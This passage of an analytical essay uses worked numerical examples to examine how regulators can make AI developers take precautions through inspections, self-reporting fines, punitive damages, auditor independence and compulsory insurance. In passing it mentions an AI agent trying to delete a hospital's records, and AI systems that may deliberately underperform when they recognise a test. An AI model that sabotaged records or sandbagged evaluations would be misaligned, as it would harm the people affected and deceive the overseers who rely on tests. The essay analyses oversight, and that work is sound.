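The losses interact partly because an agent can lie and then change its hidden actions to suit the lie. Suppose the risky developer in the side-bet example can spend 5 to cut its probability of harm from 3% to 2%. If it poses as safe and takes these precautions, it expects to lose 10 on the bet and spends 5, which leaves it a profit of 5. To deter this combination, the bet has to pay 15 if no harm occurs and cost 1,485 if it does. But the total stake of 1,500 is more than the harm, so the safe developer may overspend on precautions.

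In another of Tian's examples, the two losses do add up exactly. The agent's effort makes a signal about the future more accurate but doesn't change how often each value of the signal occurs. A safety test could have this property if careless and thorough testing both flagged half of all systems, but only thorough testing usually flagged the right ones. No payment based on the test results alone can then reward thoroughness, so the agent makes no effort. The principal would have to compare the results with later harm, which brings back the lag.

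Hiriart and Martimort (2004) study a firm that privately knows its production costs, takes hidden care to prevent environmental damage and has limited liability. Under the best regulation, the firm receives only the rent that motivates care, with nothing extra for its private knowledge of costs. In the running example, a developer with no assets needs a rent of about 317 to take precautions. It would still accept the contract if its production costs were 20 higher, so a regulator that can't see those costs doesn't need to pay extra in case they are high.

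### The theorems compared

The table lists the conditions each result requires and how much of the result a regulator can still use when harm is revealed late and effort is hidden.

| Result | Key assumption | What breaks it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Each party's payoff depends only on what it knows itself | The developer knows more than the public about expected harm | Sharing out things such as test slots |
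| AGV | As for VCG, and nobody learns about the others before reporting | Expected harm, as for VCG; repeated dealings | Sharing out test slots without outside money |
| Mezzetti | Final payments can wait until everyone knows how they fared | Long lags, limited assets, victims with no reason to report | Full liability for harm that comes to light quickly |
| Athey and Segal | Private values; for a balanced budget, also independent types | Hidden effort that changes how often others suffer harm | Full liability, with outside money to cover the difference |
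| Cremer and McLean | Correlated information and bets of any size | Limited assets, risk aversion, rivals that both lie | A quick check on reported risk, but no incentive for effort |
| *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* | A verifiable later signal and a risk-neutral seller that can pay | Limited assets, long lags, disagreement about probabilities, cancelled bets | A smaller bet that removes part of the gain from lying |

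## Acting on earlier signals: inspections, audits, near misses and self-reports

Because serious harm is rare, liability for it motivates precautions in the running example only if the developer has at least 333 to lose. A smaller penalty can motivate the same precautions if it applies to a more common event, such as a near miss in which an AI agent tries to delete a hospital's records and fails only because somebody notices in time. If the probability of a near miss is 20% without precautions and 10% with them, a penalty of 10/0.10, or 100, is enough. A developer with assets of 200 can pay that.

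Early signals also shorten the lag. If near misses come to light within a year and harm takes five years to appear, a developer that discounts at 15% needs a stake of 116 when the contract acts on near misses and 706 when it acts on harm.

### The informativeness principle

Holmström's 1979 paper gives a general rule for choosing signals, now called the informativeness principle. A contract with a risk-averse agent should depend on a signal y, as well as on the outcome x, whenever y adds evidence about effort that x does not already contain. The test is the likelihood ratio for the two together:

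f_L(x, y) / f_H(x, y).

Pay should vary with y if the ratio varies with y for a given x; otherwise, paying on y only adds risk.

The table applies this to near misses and harm, assuming that the two occur independently at any given level of developer effort.

| Event that triggers the penalty | Probability without precautions | Probability with precautions | Stake needed | Rent if the whole stake is a bonus |
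|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 5% | 2% | 333 | 317 |
| Near miss | 20% | 10% | 100 | 80 |
| Either | 24% | 11.8% | 82 | 62 |

Harm still provides evidence about effort after the principal has seen whether there was a near miss, so using both lowers the stake from 100 to 82. The fall in rent fits a consequence of the principle described in *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (2023): the principal needs to pay a lower wage when output is more informative about effort.

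A signal can be worth using even if the agent has no influence over it. For example, if the same hackers broke into every developer's systems in the same month, a break-in at one developer is weaker evidence that the developer was careless, and its penalty should be smaller.

The principle can fail for a risk-neutral developer with nothing to lose. Inderst and Opp showed in a model that the cheapest contract then pays only after the record that is the strongest evidence of care. In the running example, that is a record with no harm. A forensic report written after a harm would not reduce the bonus unless it could be better evidence of care than a clean record. The principle also assumes the signal is free and verifiable, but a regulator usually has to pay for evidence, and a developer can often hide its near misses.

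### Inspections with a limited budget

An inspector who can establish whether the developer took its precautions provides much better evidence than a near miss. Suppose the developer has 200 to lose, precautions cost 10, and inspectors never make mistakes. A 5% chance of inspection is then enough to make precautions worthwhile without any liability for harm, because the expected loss from skipping them is 5% of 200, or 10. If the developer also loses its assets when harm occurs, the chance of inspection can fall to about 2.1%. With that liability still in place, it has to rise to about 8.4% if inspectors notice missing precautions only one time in four.

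Fallah and Jordan (2024), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study a principal that can combine inspections with pay. The agent decides how hard to work and, separately, whether to take a safety step that costs κ. If it skips the step, a disastrous side effect occurs with probability α. The principal pays a share γ of the reward R and inspects with probability β before the reward arrives. An inspection reveals only whether the agent took the safety step. The agent gets no pay if an inspector catches it or the side effect occurs. With c as the cost of the work itself, its expected profit is

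- γR − c − κ if it takes the safety step, and
- (1 − β)(1 − α)γR − c if it does not.

Without inspections, an agent that skips the step loses at most αR in expected pay, even if the contract lets it keep the entire reward. If αR is less than κ even for the most valuable work the agent could do, the side effect is too rare for any contract of this kind to make the agent act safely, and inspections are necessary.

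In this example, a job is worth 100 to the principal and costs the agent 20, plus 10 for the safety step. If the agent skips that step, there is a 5% chance of a side effect. The table shows the principal's best contract for three inspection costs.

| Cost of one inspection | Agent's pay | Chance of inspection | Principal's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 30% | 45 |
| 100 | 32 | 27% | 60 |
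| 200 | 46 | 18% | 81 |

When inspections become more expensive, the principal inspects less and pays more, so that the agent has more to lose if caught. Fallah and Jordan prove that this holds generally in their model. They also prove that pay rises when the safety step becomes more expensive. The chance of inspection may then rise or fall, because higher pay can substitute for inspections.

In the model, an agent can lose only its pay. If the agent in this example could also lose 200 of its own, pay of 30 would be enough without inspections, because a 5% chance of losing 230 outweighs the 10 it saves.

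Supervision becomes harder when one agency has many agents to supervise and a fixed number of inspectors. Dividing inspections equally can be wasteful, even when the agents are identical. In one of Fallah and Jordan's examples, a principal has two identical agents and ten extra percentage points of inspection to allocate. It earns more than 3 in total if it allocates all ten to one agent, but less than 2.6 if it splits them equally.

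In their case study, agents are alike except that half are expensive to inspect. Once there are enough agents, the principal never inspects the expensive half and instead pays them more to act safely. Agents can therefore gain by making themselves hard to inspect, for instance by keeping poor records. A regulator could remove much of this advantage by billing each developer for its own inspection.

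When side effects are rare, high pay alone cannot keep every agent safe, contrary to the case study's assumption. In the example above, an agent that keeps the whole 100 must still face a 1 in 19 chance of inspection, so an agency with one inspection a year could supervise at most 19 such agents. For rare AI disasters, the greater danger is that the agency will have too few inspectors to keep all developers acting safely, rather than that it will overlook the opaque ones.

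An agency can also use past results to decide whom to inspect. Fallah and Jordan describe a scheme by Harrington (1988) that divides firms into two groups, one of which faces more frequent inspections and steeper fines. Firms move between the groups according to their performance. A firm that fails an inspection therefore risks a move to the stricter group as well as a fine, which helps when a single fine can't be large enough.

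### Paying for a second look

A signal that costs little to observe, such as a near miss, can help a regulator decide where to spend money on inspections. With 200 at stake, random inspections must reach 5% of developers to deter carelessness. If careless developers have a near miss 20% of the time, the regulator can inspect them at the same 5% rate by following up on a quarter of near misses. Careful developers have half as many near misses, so the regulator inspects only 2.5% of careful developers. They also pay no penalty, whereas a fine for every near miss would penalize them too.

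*Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, analyses contracts of this kind. The principal sees a free signal, such as whether a piece of code compiles, and can then buy a second opinion, such as a programmer's review. The paper warns that the cost of the second opinion can cancel the gain from the agent's effort. Suppose an action costs the agent 1 and produces a result worth 2, but the principal can confirm the action only by paying 1 for a review. The review then costs as much as the surplus the action creates.

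Random reviews could solve this in theory, but the argument, like Mirrlees's scheme, depends on payments that no real principal could make. In one of Garbuz and colleagues' examples, the action the principal wants costs the agent 1 more than its two alternatives, and a review costs 1. If reviews are not random, the principal does best to order one after a favourable first signal and pay 16.67 if the review is favourable too. Its expected cost is 6.6, of which 6 goes to the agent and 0.6 to reviews. If it instead reviews a random 1% of those cases and pays 1,667 after a favourable review, the agent's incentives are the same and the total cost falls to about 6.006. Reviewing even less often, with a proportionally larger payment, always saves a little more, so no best contract exists.

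Garbuz and colleagues consider two more realistic restrictions, each of which restores a best contract:

- If a review can never increase pay, the principal reviews 62.5% of the cases and the total cost is 6.375.
- If the principal can't commit to a review rate in advance, it reviews 52.5% and the cost is 6.315.

The second restriction arises because any inspector has little reason to review an agent when the contract works. The agent has already done the right thing, so a review costs money without changing what the agent did. The principal will review at random only if each review saves, on average, as much in pay as it costs. A public safety regulator usually saves no money by finding a fault, so it needs a legal duty to inspect or a budget reserved for inspections.

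The same five researchers apply the model to AI services in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026). As in Velasevic and colleagues' work, the provider may secretly use a cheaper AI model than the client wants. The first test uses 805 prompts from an existing benchmark and lets the provider choose among three OpenAI models. The client sees for free whether an answer is longer than 250 characters and can pay for a human comparison with a reference answer. Each answer that beats the reference is worth $2 to the client.

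Under the best contract, the client pays 3 cents for a long answer without checking it. The client sends short answers for human comparison and pays 47 cents for each one that wins. The provider then uses GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. The client earns $1.00 on average, 14% more than under the best contract without selective checks.

A second experiment uses 500 software bugs. The client first runs two tests on the provider's work and can then run eight more. When testing is cheap, the client should run the extra tests after the first two succeed. As the cost rises, the client should run them only after both fail, and eventually not at all. Extra scrutiny of suspicious cases is therefore not always the best policy.

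Saig and colleagues calculated these contracts from benchmark data, with no real providers involved, and the $2 value is an assumption. The hidden choice was model quality, which affects every answer. Safety effort may affect only one answer in a million, in which case neither the free signal nor the human comparison would reveal much about it.

The best policy can also be hard to compute when the agent has many ways to cut corners. Saig and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can always come within a constant factor of the best result. In the proof, each shortcut shows up only in certain inspections, and the principal has to find the cheapest set of inspections that exposes every shortcut. The problem becomes manageable if the agent has only a few options or if the two evaluations are independent.

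### Penalties for smaller harms

Regulators can inspect only for precautions they know about. Penalties for smaller harms don't require that knowledge, and they may work even when a catastrophe would leave nobody able to pay. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm small enough to compensate but the developer also risked a much larger one. In its simplest form, the calculation is

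punitive damages = expected loss that no court could collect / probability of a smaller harm that a court can deal with.

Suppose precautions reduce the probability that a system causes a catastrophe of 100,000 from 0.05% to 0.02%. If liability for the catastrophe were the only incentive, the developer would need a stake of 33,333. Precautions also reduce the probability that the system causes a harm of 100 from 20% to 10%.

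| | Without precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from catastrophe | 50 | 20 |
| Punitive damages for each smaller harm | 250 | 200 |
| Compensation for each smaller harm | 100 | 100 |
| Developer's expected payment | 70 | 30 |

In both columns, the expected payment equals the expected harm of both kinds. The developer therefore gains 40 by taking precautions that cost 10, and never pays more than 350.

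The court can choose between awards of 250 and 200 only if it knows how careful the developer was. If it can't tell, a single award of 300 provides the right incentive, because the precautions reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 30 and the chance of a smaller harm by ten percentage points. A careful developer then expects to pay 40 in total, 10 more than the harm it causes, so it may stay out of the market.

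The proposal depends on the two harms having common causes. Suppose a filter that costs 5 would make the smaller harm as rare as the precautions do but leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. The developer would install the filter and skip the precautions. Weil would award higher damages when the precautions that prevent the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. A court would then have to judge, after one accident, how an unfamiliar technology might fail on a much larger scale.

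It would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If its estimate is ten times too high, the award rises from 300 to 3,000, which is more than many developers could pay and enough to discourage worthwhile releases. Some catastrophes may happen without any smaller harm beforehand, in which case no award could deter them.

American law is a further obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but under the formula careful developers would pay them too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. The award of 300 is three times the compensation of 100, but it would be 60 times the compensation if the smaller harm were 5. Usually nobody can sue over a near miss that hurts no one, so a regulator would probably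 have to impose any penalty for it.

### Why a lower penalty for disclosure works

A regulator can penalise near misses only if it knows about them. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how a regulator can get offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence. Suppose the regulator discovers one in four hidden near misses and fines the developer 400 for each one it discovers. A developer that hides a near miss then expects to pay 100. If the fine for a reported near miss is just under 100, the developer will report it. Deterrence is practically unchanged, because a near miss costs the developer about 100 either way.

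The regulator saves money because it doesn't need to investigate developers that have already confessed. Risk-averse developers benefit too, because they would rather pay 100 for certain than risk paying 400. For AI, an early report also lets other developers look for the same fault before it causes harm.

The reduced fine for reporting can't exceed what a developer expects to pay if it stays silent. A developer with assets of only 200 expects to pay 50 for silence, so it won't report if the fine for reporting is 100. Similarly, if hidden near misses come to light only after five years, the fine for silence has to rise from 400 to about 847 to keep the fine for reporting at 100.

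Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done, but a developer may have to search its logs to find out, as Anthropic did when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Suppose a search costs 2 and always finds the near miss if there was one. With the fines above, a careful developer expects to pay 10 in fines whether it stays ignorant or searches and reports, so it saves 2 by not searching. Raising the fine for hidden near misses to 480 is just enough to make the search worthwhile. A careful developer that stays ignorant then expects to pay 12, the same as the cost of the search plus the expected fine for reporting.

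*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) examines why an agent might conceal information even when it has done nothing wrong. A company hires a scientist to develop a drug, and only the scientist sees early evidence that the drug will probably work. Because success now looks more likely, a smaller bonus would be enough to keep the scientist working. A scientist who expects the company to cut the bonus in response won't report the evidence.

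Li shows that no contract is better for the company than a schedule of bonuses announced in advance, with pay unaffected by any report. This holds even when the scientist can prove the finding, because proof prevents false reports but doesn't stop the scientist from hiding a true one. Similarly, a safety regulator that requires documents will see fewer invented results but won't necessarily see more real ones.

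In the model, the company can get the scientist to report bad news more easily, at least when work on a bad project isn't worth its cost and the absence of news is encouraging. Suppose each attempt costs the scientist 1 and seems to have a 40% chance of success, so the company offers a bonus of 2.5 for success. If the scientist learns that the chance is only 10%, another attempt would earn 0.25 on average, which is less than its cost, so the scientist is happy to stop and gains nothing by hiding the news.

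AI developers often have more to lose from disclosure. Suppose a developer expects to earn 60 from a system, learns of a dangerous flaw, and knows that reporting it will cancel the release. If a hidden flaw has a one in four chance of being discovered, the fine for hiding it must exceed 240 for reporting to be the more profitable choice, even if reporting carries no fine. A regulator can lower the required fine by allowing a delayed release once the developer has fixed the flaw.

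### The safety that nobody measures

All these instruments reward the measurable part of safety, and Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why that can backfire. In their model, an agent divides its effort between several tasks. If working more on one task makes it harder to work on another, a strong reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. For example, a teacher rewarded for test scores may drill pupils for the test and neglect what it leaves out.

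A developer might divide its safety budget between running standard tests and looking for problems that nobody has thought to test for. Suppose that spending m on the tests and u on the search prevents 6√m + 6√u of expected harm. Without a special incentive, the developer spends 5 on each, perhaps out of professional pride, and prevents 26.8. The regulator then offers a large bonus for good test results. The developer raises its safety budget from 10 to 14 and spends all of it on the tests. Its scores improve, but it now prevents only 22.4 of expected harm, less than before the bonus.

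Holmström and Milgrom conclude that weak incentives, or even a fixed wage, can be best when important work is hard to measure. This qualifies the informativeness principle, because the principal may have to attach little money to the test score even though it is evidence of effort. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that strong rewards for the measurable tasks don't draw effort away from the others. A developer could pay the team that runs the standard tests by results and give the team that looks for unknown problems a fixed salary.

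Better measurement also reduces the distortion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes test environments that stop a developer from seeing or influencing an auditor's tests, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them. The tests still cover only what the auditor thought to look for, and some AI systems may deliberately underperform when they recognise a test.

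Liability for harm encourages tested and untested precautions alike, because a failure of either can cause harm. A regulator that introduces rewards for early signals should therefore keep liability as well, even where it provides only part of the incentive needed.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

A regulator that lacks expertise may rely on outside auditors, but an auditor's effort and honesty are also hidden. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 1 a year from a developer and will lose the contract if it reports a serious fault. At a discount rate of 15%, the contract is worth about 6.7. If only one concealed fault in five is discovered, and only after five years, the penalty must be about 71 times the annual profit to make honest reporting worthwhile, and a small audit firm may be unable to pay that much.

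Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor's fee should not depend on the audit's findings, but that this isn't enough, since the auditor may still worry about future work. Evaluators of AI systems also risk losing access to the next model if they publish an unwelcome result, because developers take part voluntarily.

Under their proposal, lead auditors would own no direct stake in the developer. Audit firms would keep audits separate from consulting, disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods when staff move between the audit and AI industries. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would infer that the withheld information was unfavorable, so refusing would no longer be a safe way to hide a problem.

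Audit firms would also avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. There are so few leading AI developers that specialised auditors might struggle to stay below such a limit, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher one. A higher limit would leave auditors more exposed to pressure from their largest clients.

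None of these safeguards changes who chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives, including payment by insurers, large customers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. If a regulator also assigned the auditors, an auditor would no longer lose the 6.7 in the example by giving an adverse report. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they find little evidence on how well the alternatives work and recommend none yet. They want progress on the question by the end of 2026.

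Even an independent auditor can report only what it can check. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and they could rule out significant deception only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a contract that pays a bonus for a clean audit today rewards the developer partly for what it tells the auditor.

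### Rules before release and liability after harm

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) explains why neither safety rules nor liability is usually enough alone. Liability lets developers use what they know about their own risks, but it deters them less when they have few assets or may escape a lawsuit. Safety rules apply regardless of a developer's assets, but a regulator that can't tell how risky each developer is has to set the same standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others.

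Suppose the precautions in the running example have two parts, each of which cuts the probability of harm by 1.5 percentage points and so reduces expected harm by 15. An inspector can verify the first part, which costs 8. The second costs 2, and nobody can verify it. The developer has assets of 200, so under liability each part reduces the developer's expected liability by 3.

| Policy | Precautions taken | Net benefit to society |
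|---|---|---|
| Liability only | Unverifiable part | 13 |
| Safety rule only | Verifiable part | 7 |
| Both | Both parts | 20 |

The rule makes a developer with limited assets take the precaution that is too expensive for it to take voluntarily, and liability makes it take the one that an inspector can't see. The combination would fail if complying with the rule protected the developer from lawsuits, as it would under a law that treats a passed audit as a defence. The developer would then stop taking the precaution that the inspector can't see.

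In Shavell's model, the best standard is lower when combined with liability than when used alone. Liability leads riskier developers that can pay for harm to exceed the minimum, so the regulator need not impose expensive precautions on developers whose systems are fairly safe.

The division of labour also affects who should enforce each part. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) finds that when a firm may be able to corrupt its monitors, separating the monitor who acts before an accident from the one who investigates afterwards helps prevent capture. An agency that approved an AI system has more reason than a court or separate investigator to overlook evidence that the developer misled it, because that evidence also exposes the agency's own mistake.

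## Making insurers, lenders, suppliers and the state share liability

In the running example, a developer with 200 in assets skips the precautions because a harm of 1,000 can cost it no more than 200. The law can make someone with more money, such as an insurer, a lender, a customer or the state, pay the rest, which makes victims more likely to be compensated. But the developer takes more care only if the new payer can observe the developer's precautions or put more of the developer's money at stake.

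### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

Suppose a developer may release a system only if its assets and insurance together cover the full harm of 1,000. A developer with 200 then has to buy a little over 800 of cover. If the insurer can see precautions, it charges about 16 to a developer that takes them and 42 to one that doesn't. The developer also risks what is left of its own assets, so its total expected cost is 20 with precautions and 50 without. It therefore has the same incentive as a developer that can pay for all the harm, and it spends the 10 that precautions cost.

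Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares this kind of rule with one that bars firms whose assets are too small. A minimum of 333 would exclude the developer with 200, however useful its system. Under compulsory insurance, the developer needs only enough money for the premium. Shavell proves that if insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement. The best insurance requirement may be less than full cover, because some people who should take part can't afford the premium for full cover. If they can borrow against their expected earnings to pay it, as companies often can, full cover is best.

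If the insurer can't see precautions, insurance weakens the incentive to take them. A policy that paid the whole 1,000 would leave the developer with nothing to lose from harm, so even a very rich developer would skip the precautions. A policy that covers only what the developer can't pay can still weaken the incentive, because the premium reduces the assets the developer has at stake. A developer with 340 takes the precautions when uninsured, since they save it 3% of 340, or 10.2. After paying even the lower premium, it has less than 333 left and skips them. This affects only developers with assets of roughly 333 to 347, because premiums are small when harm is rare.

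The table shows the net benefit to society from a system worth either 60 or 40 to its developer and nothing to anyone else. As in Shavell's model, precautions take effort rather than money, and victims can't collect damages out of the developer's gain from the activity.

| Rule | Assets 200, system worth 60 | Assets 200, system worth 40 | Assets 340, system worth 60 | Assets 340, system worth 40 |
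|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 10 | −10 | 30 | 10 |
| Minimum assets of 333 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Full insurance, insurer sees precautions | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Full insurance, insurer can't see them | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Even an insurer that can't see precautions can stop a harmful release. Without insurance, a developer with 200 would release the system worth 40. If it has to insure, it expects to pay 50, so it holds the system back. But the same requirement makes the developer with 340 careless or drives it out of the market. Shavell finds that either kind of requirement can be better when insurers can't observe care.

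In one of his examples, compulsory insurance works better than a minimum asset requirement even though care makes no difference. An activity has a one in ten chance of causing a harm of 100, so the expected harm is 10. The activity is worth 15 to a third of people and 5 to everyone else, so only the first group should take part. The minimum asset requirement has to be 50 to deter the second group, because anyone with less expects to pay under 5 in damages. Compulsory insurance costs 10, which also deters the second group, but it admits people in the first group with assets between 10 and 50, whom the asset requirement would exclude.

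An asset requirement should always be lower than the possible harm. People whose assets fall just short of the harm behave almost as well as they should, so letting them take part does society almost no harm and preserves the useful activities among them. Shavell also warns against either requirement when the victims are the firm's own customers and know the risk, since they can already refuse to buy or demand a lower price.

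Evidence from Texas suggests that these rules can work. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a bond and insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved and their output fell, while larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites the study as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But oil wells are an easier case than AI because insurers have decades of experience with how wells fail.

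### When insurers reduce risk

An insurer that charges enough can profit from a risk without reducing it. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asks when insurance makes a firm safer. The insurer's efforts to prevent losses have to outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Firms must also either not bear the full cost of the harm they cause or misjudge that cost, because otherwise insurance could only make them less careful.

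Insurers can set premiums according to each customer's risk, make customers bear part of the loss, inspect, enforce safety codes and refuse cover. They can also pay for safety research. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes and develops safer designs. A few large insurers could organise this more easily than millions of drivers, and they gain from safer cars whichever manufacturer sells them. Trout regards such cooperation as the exception. Critics of regulation by insurance say that some insurers underprice risk to win customers, and others encourage customers to meet requirements only on paper or hide information.

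Trout thinks insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that harm people who are not the firm's customers, because bystanders can't punish an unsafe product by leaving, as customers can. People also tend to neglect very unlikely disasters, whereas insurers have to plan for them. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability.

Trout finds little evidence that the leading AI developers are judgment-proof, although some harms would exceed any company's assets. He puts more weight on the race for market share, safety research that also benefits rivals, overconfident founders, and the damage one firm's disaster would do to the whole industry.

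Premiums alone would not stop developers from racing, because a developer that pays accurately priced premiums faces the same trade-off between speed and safety as one that pays for harm directly. The insurer also has to take other steps, such as requiring a minimum standard or funding research that no single developer would pay for.

#### The cover that exists now

Insurers are far from doing this for AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that ordinary business policies cover most AI agent risk without mentioning it or charging for it. This is the worst case in Shavell's model, because the premium doesn't respond to precautions at all. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.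 Some insurers have started to exclude AI from coverage, which makes customers bear the losses again but leaves some victims without a solvent party to sue.

Insurers also can't rely on past losses to set premiums, because the technology changes too fast. Trout and colleagues, many of whom work in insurance, propose basing premiums on tests of each AI agent's performance. That is reasonable for frequent mistakes, but such tests may reveal little about a flaw that causes harm once in a million uses.

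Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one model could cause losses for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 customers for 10 each, and each has a 2% chance of making a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay 20 a year and has less than a 1 in 200 chance of paying more than 60. If all the claims come from the same flaw, it has a 2% chance of owing the full 1,000. An insurer with capital of 60 would then be judgment-proof itself. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at model suppliers. Customers' policies would then not cover the harm that the suppliers are best placed to prevent.

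#### A narrow mandate

Trout (2025) proposes requiring a few major developers to buy deep cover for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, rather than shallow cover for every kind of AI harm. He also wants to bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive leaves the risk with the developer's owners and gives no outsider a reason to check the developer's safety.

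Ideally, a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, would provide the cover. A monopoly insurer doesn't have to underprice risk to keep its customers, and it can fund research without helping a rival. Trout thinks the arrangement would work best if developers alone were liable for such catastrophes, whether or not they were at fault, which would leave less to litigate. He doesn't expect the market to create such an insurer without a mandate.

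A mutual still has to observe its members. Suppose five developers share every loss equally and pay the same premium. The precautions in the running example would reduce expected harm by 30, but a member that took them would save only 6 itself, so it skips them. The other four would save 24 between them, which gives them a strong reason to pay for inspections and to charge a careless member more. Developers may not want to show their systems to rivals, but the mutual's staff could inspect them in confidence.

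### Claims that arrive after the policy ends

Insurance can make a developer pay for carelessness sooner. If the harm in the running example occurs and comes to light in year five, its expected present value to a patient insurer is 38.9 without precautions and 15.6 with them. An insurer that can see precautions will therefore charge 23.4 less at the start to a developer that takes them. The same precautions would be worth only 14.2 to a developer that had to pay damages itself in year five. Charging the premium at the start removes this distortion.

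This works only if the policy sold at release covers the later harm, but most business policies last one year. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, even if the victim claims much later. A claims-made policy covers claims that victims bring during the policy period, though it often excludes harm from before an agreed date. The table shows which insurer pays when a developer renews its cover every year.

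| Type of policy | Harm in year one, claim in year five | Harm and claim in year five |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Year-one insurer | Year-five insurer |
| Claims-made | Year-five insurer | Year-five insurer |
| Policy for all later harm from one release | Insurer at release | Insurer at release |

With claims-made cover, the insurer at release expects no claims from a flaw that takes five years to surface, so it has little reason to check for one. The insurer in year five has a reason to investigate, but by then the developer has already taken or skipped the precautions. A developer that foresees this investigation will still expect to pay for carelessness eventually, unless it plans to shut down or cancel its insurance first, which would leave victims with no policy in force. Insurers sell "tail" cover for claims that arrive after a claims-made policy ends, and a law could require developers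 to buy it when they shut down or cancel.

Occurrence cover deals with late detection but not with late harm. If somebody misuses a published model four years after its release, the insurer that covered the first year owes nothing. To give that insurer a reason to check the model before release, the policy would have to cover the model for as long as it could cause harm. The insurer would have to stay solvent for that whole period, and the policy would be expensive because the insurer would be holding capital for years against a risk it could no longer reprice.

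### The state as insurer

Governments often pay after disasters that private insurers won't cover. A company that expects this help has less reason to prevent the disaster, but governments can't easily rule it out because few would abandon the victims. Trout's 2025 paper argues that the state should therefore charge for its help in advance, though he finds that states tend to set these charges poorly.

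American nuclear operators paid the government a fee based on each plant's maximum power output. The fee could influence how large a plant they built, but not how carefully they ran it. The government's terrorism insurance programme, which shares insurers' losses, doesn't match its charges to risk either. Trout cites evidence that it made insurers less careful than similar schemes in other countries did. Both programmes did get companies to buy more private insurance. The government later withdrew its nuclear guarantee and made the operators share more of the risk among themselves.

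*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a better-priced version for AI catastrophes. Any developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in regular surveys. Trout prefers this to Weil's punitive damages because developers would know in advance what they owed, and courts wouldn't have to guess how a small accident relates to a catastrophe.

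#### Rewarding estimates of events that never happen

The usual way to reward a forecaster is to compare the forecast with what happens. Under a standard quadratic rule, the penalty is proportional to the square of the forecast's error. If an expert believes a disaster has a 2% chance but reports zero, the expected penalty rises by only 0.02², or 0.0004. To make that difference worth 1,000 dollars, the penalty for a completely wrong forecast has to be 2.5 million dollars. For a 0.02% chance, it has to be 25 billion dollars. Other rules impose a larger penalty for a forecast of zero, but only after the disaster has happened, when there may be nobody left to collect it.

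Trout's scheme avoids waiting by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns a reward if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The main part of the score is

log(share who gave the answer / share that respondents predicted).

Suppose the survey asks whether a disaster has more than a 1% chance. The experts predict on average that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes score log(30/20), or about 0.41, and those who said no score log(70/80), or about −0.13. Experts expect honest answers to score higher because they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes expects that opinion to be more common than the group predicts on average.

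The score therefore rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. If the experts all rely on the same mistaken theory, they can all collect their rewards and still be wrong about the risk. The agency could test them on questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the number of near misses next year, but an expert who predicts near misses well may still be poor at predicting a catastrophe.

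Even honesty depends on each expert expecting most of the others to be honest, and Trout notes that the method is vulnerable to collusion. He would fine experts who collude, reward whistleblowers and ban private surveys shortly before the official survey, since experts could use them to predict the answers to the official one. He cites studies that support the method but says it needs more tests.

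Developers also have a reason to lie, because their answers affect their own fees. Suppose the fee is the average estimated risk times a harm of $1 billion, and there are 100 respondents. A developer that reports 2% instead of 5% lowers its own fee by $300,000. Trout suggests much larger rewards for honesty, or ignoring a developer's answer when setting its own fee. He expects that developers would then report risks honestly, since doing so would raise only their rivals' fees. But the wish to raise rivals' fees could also lead them to exaggerate.

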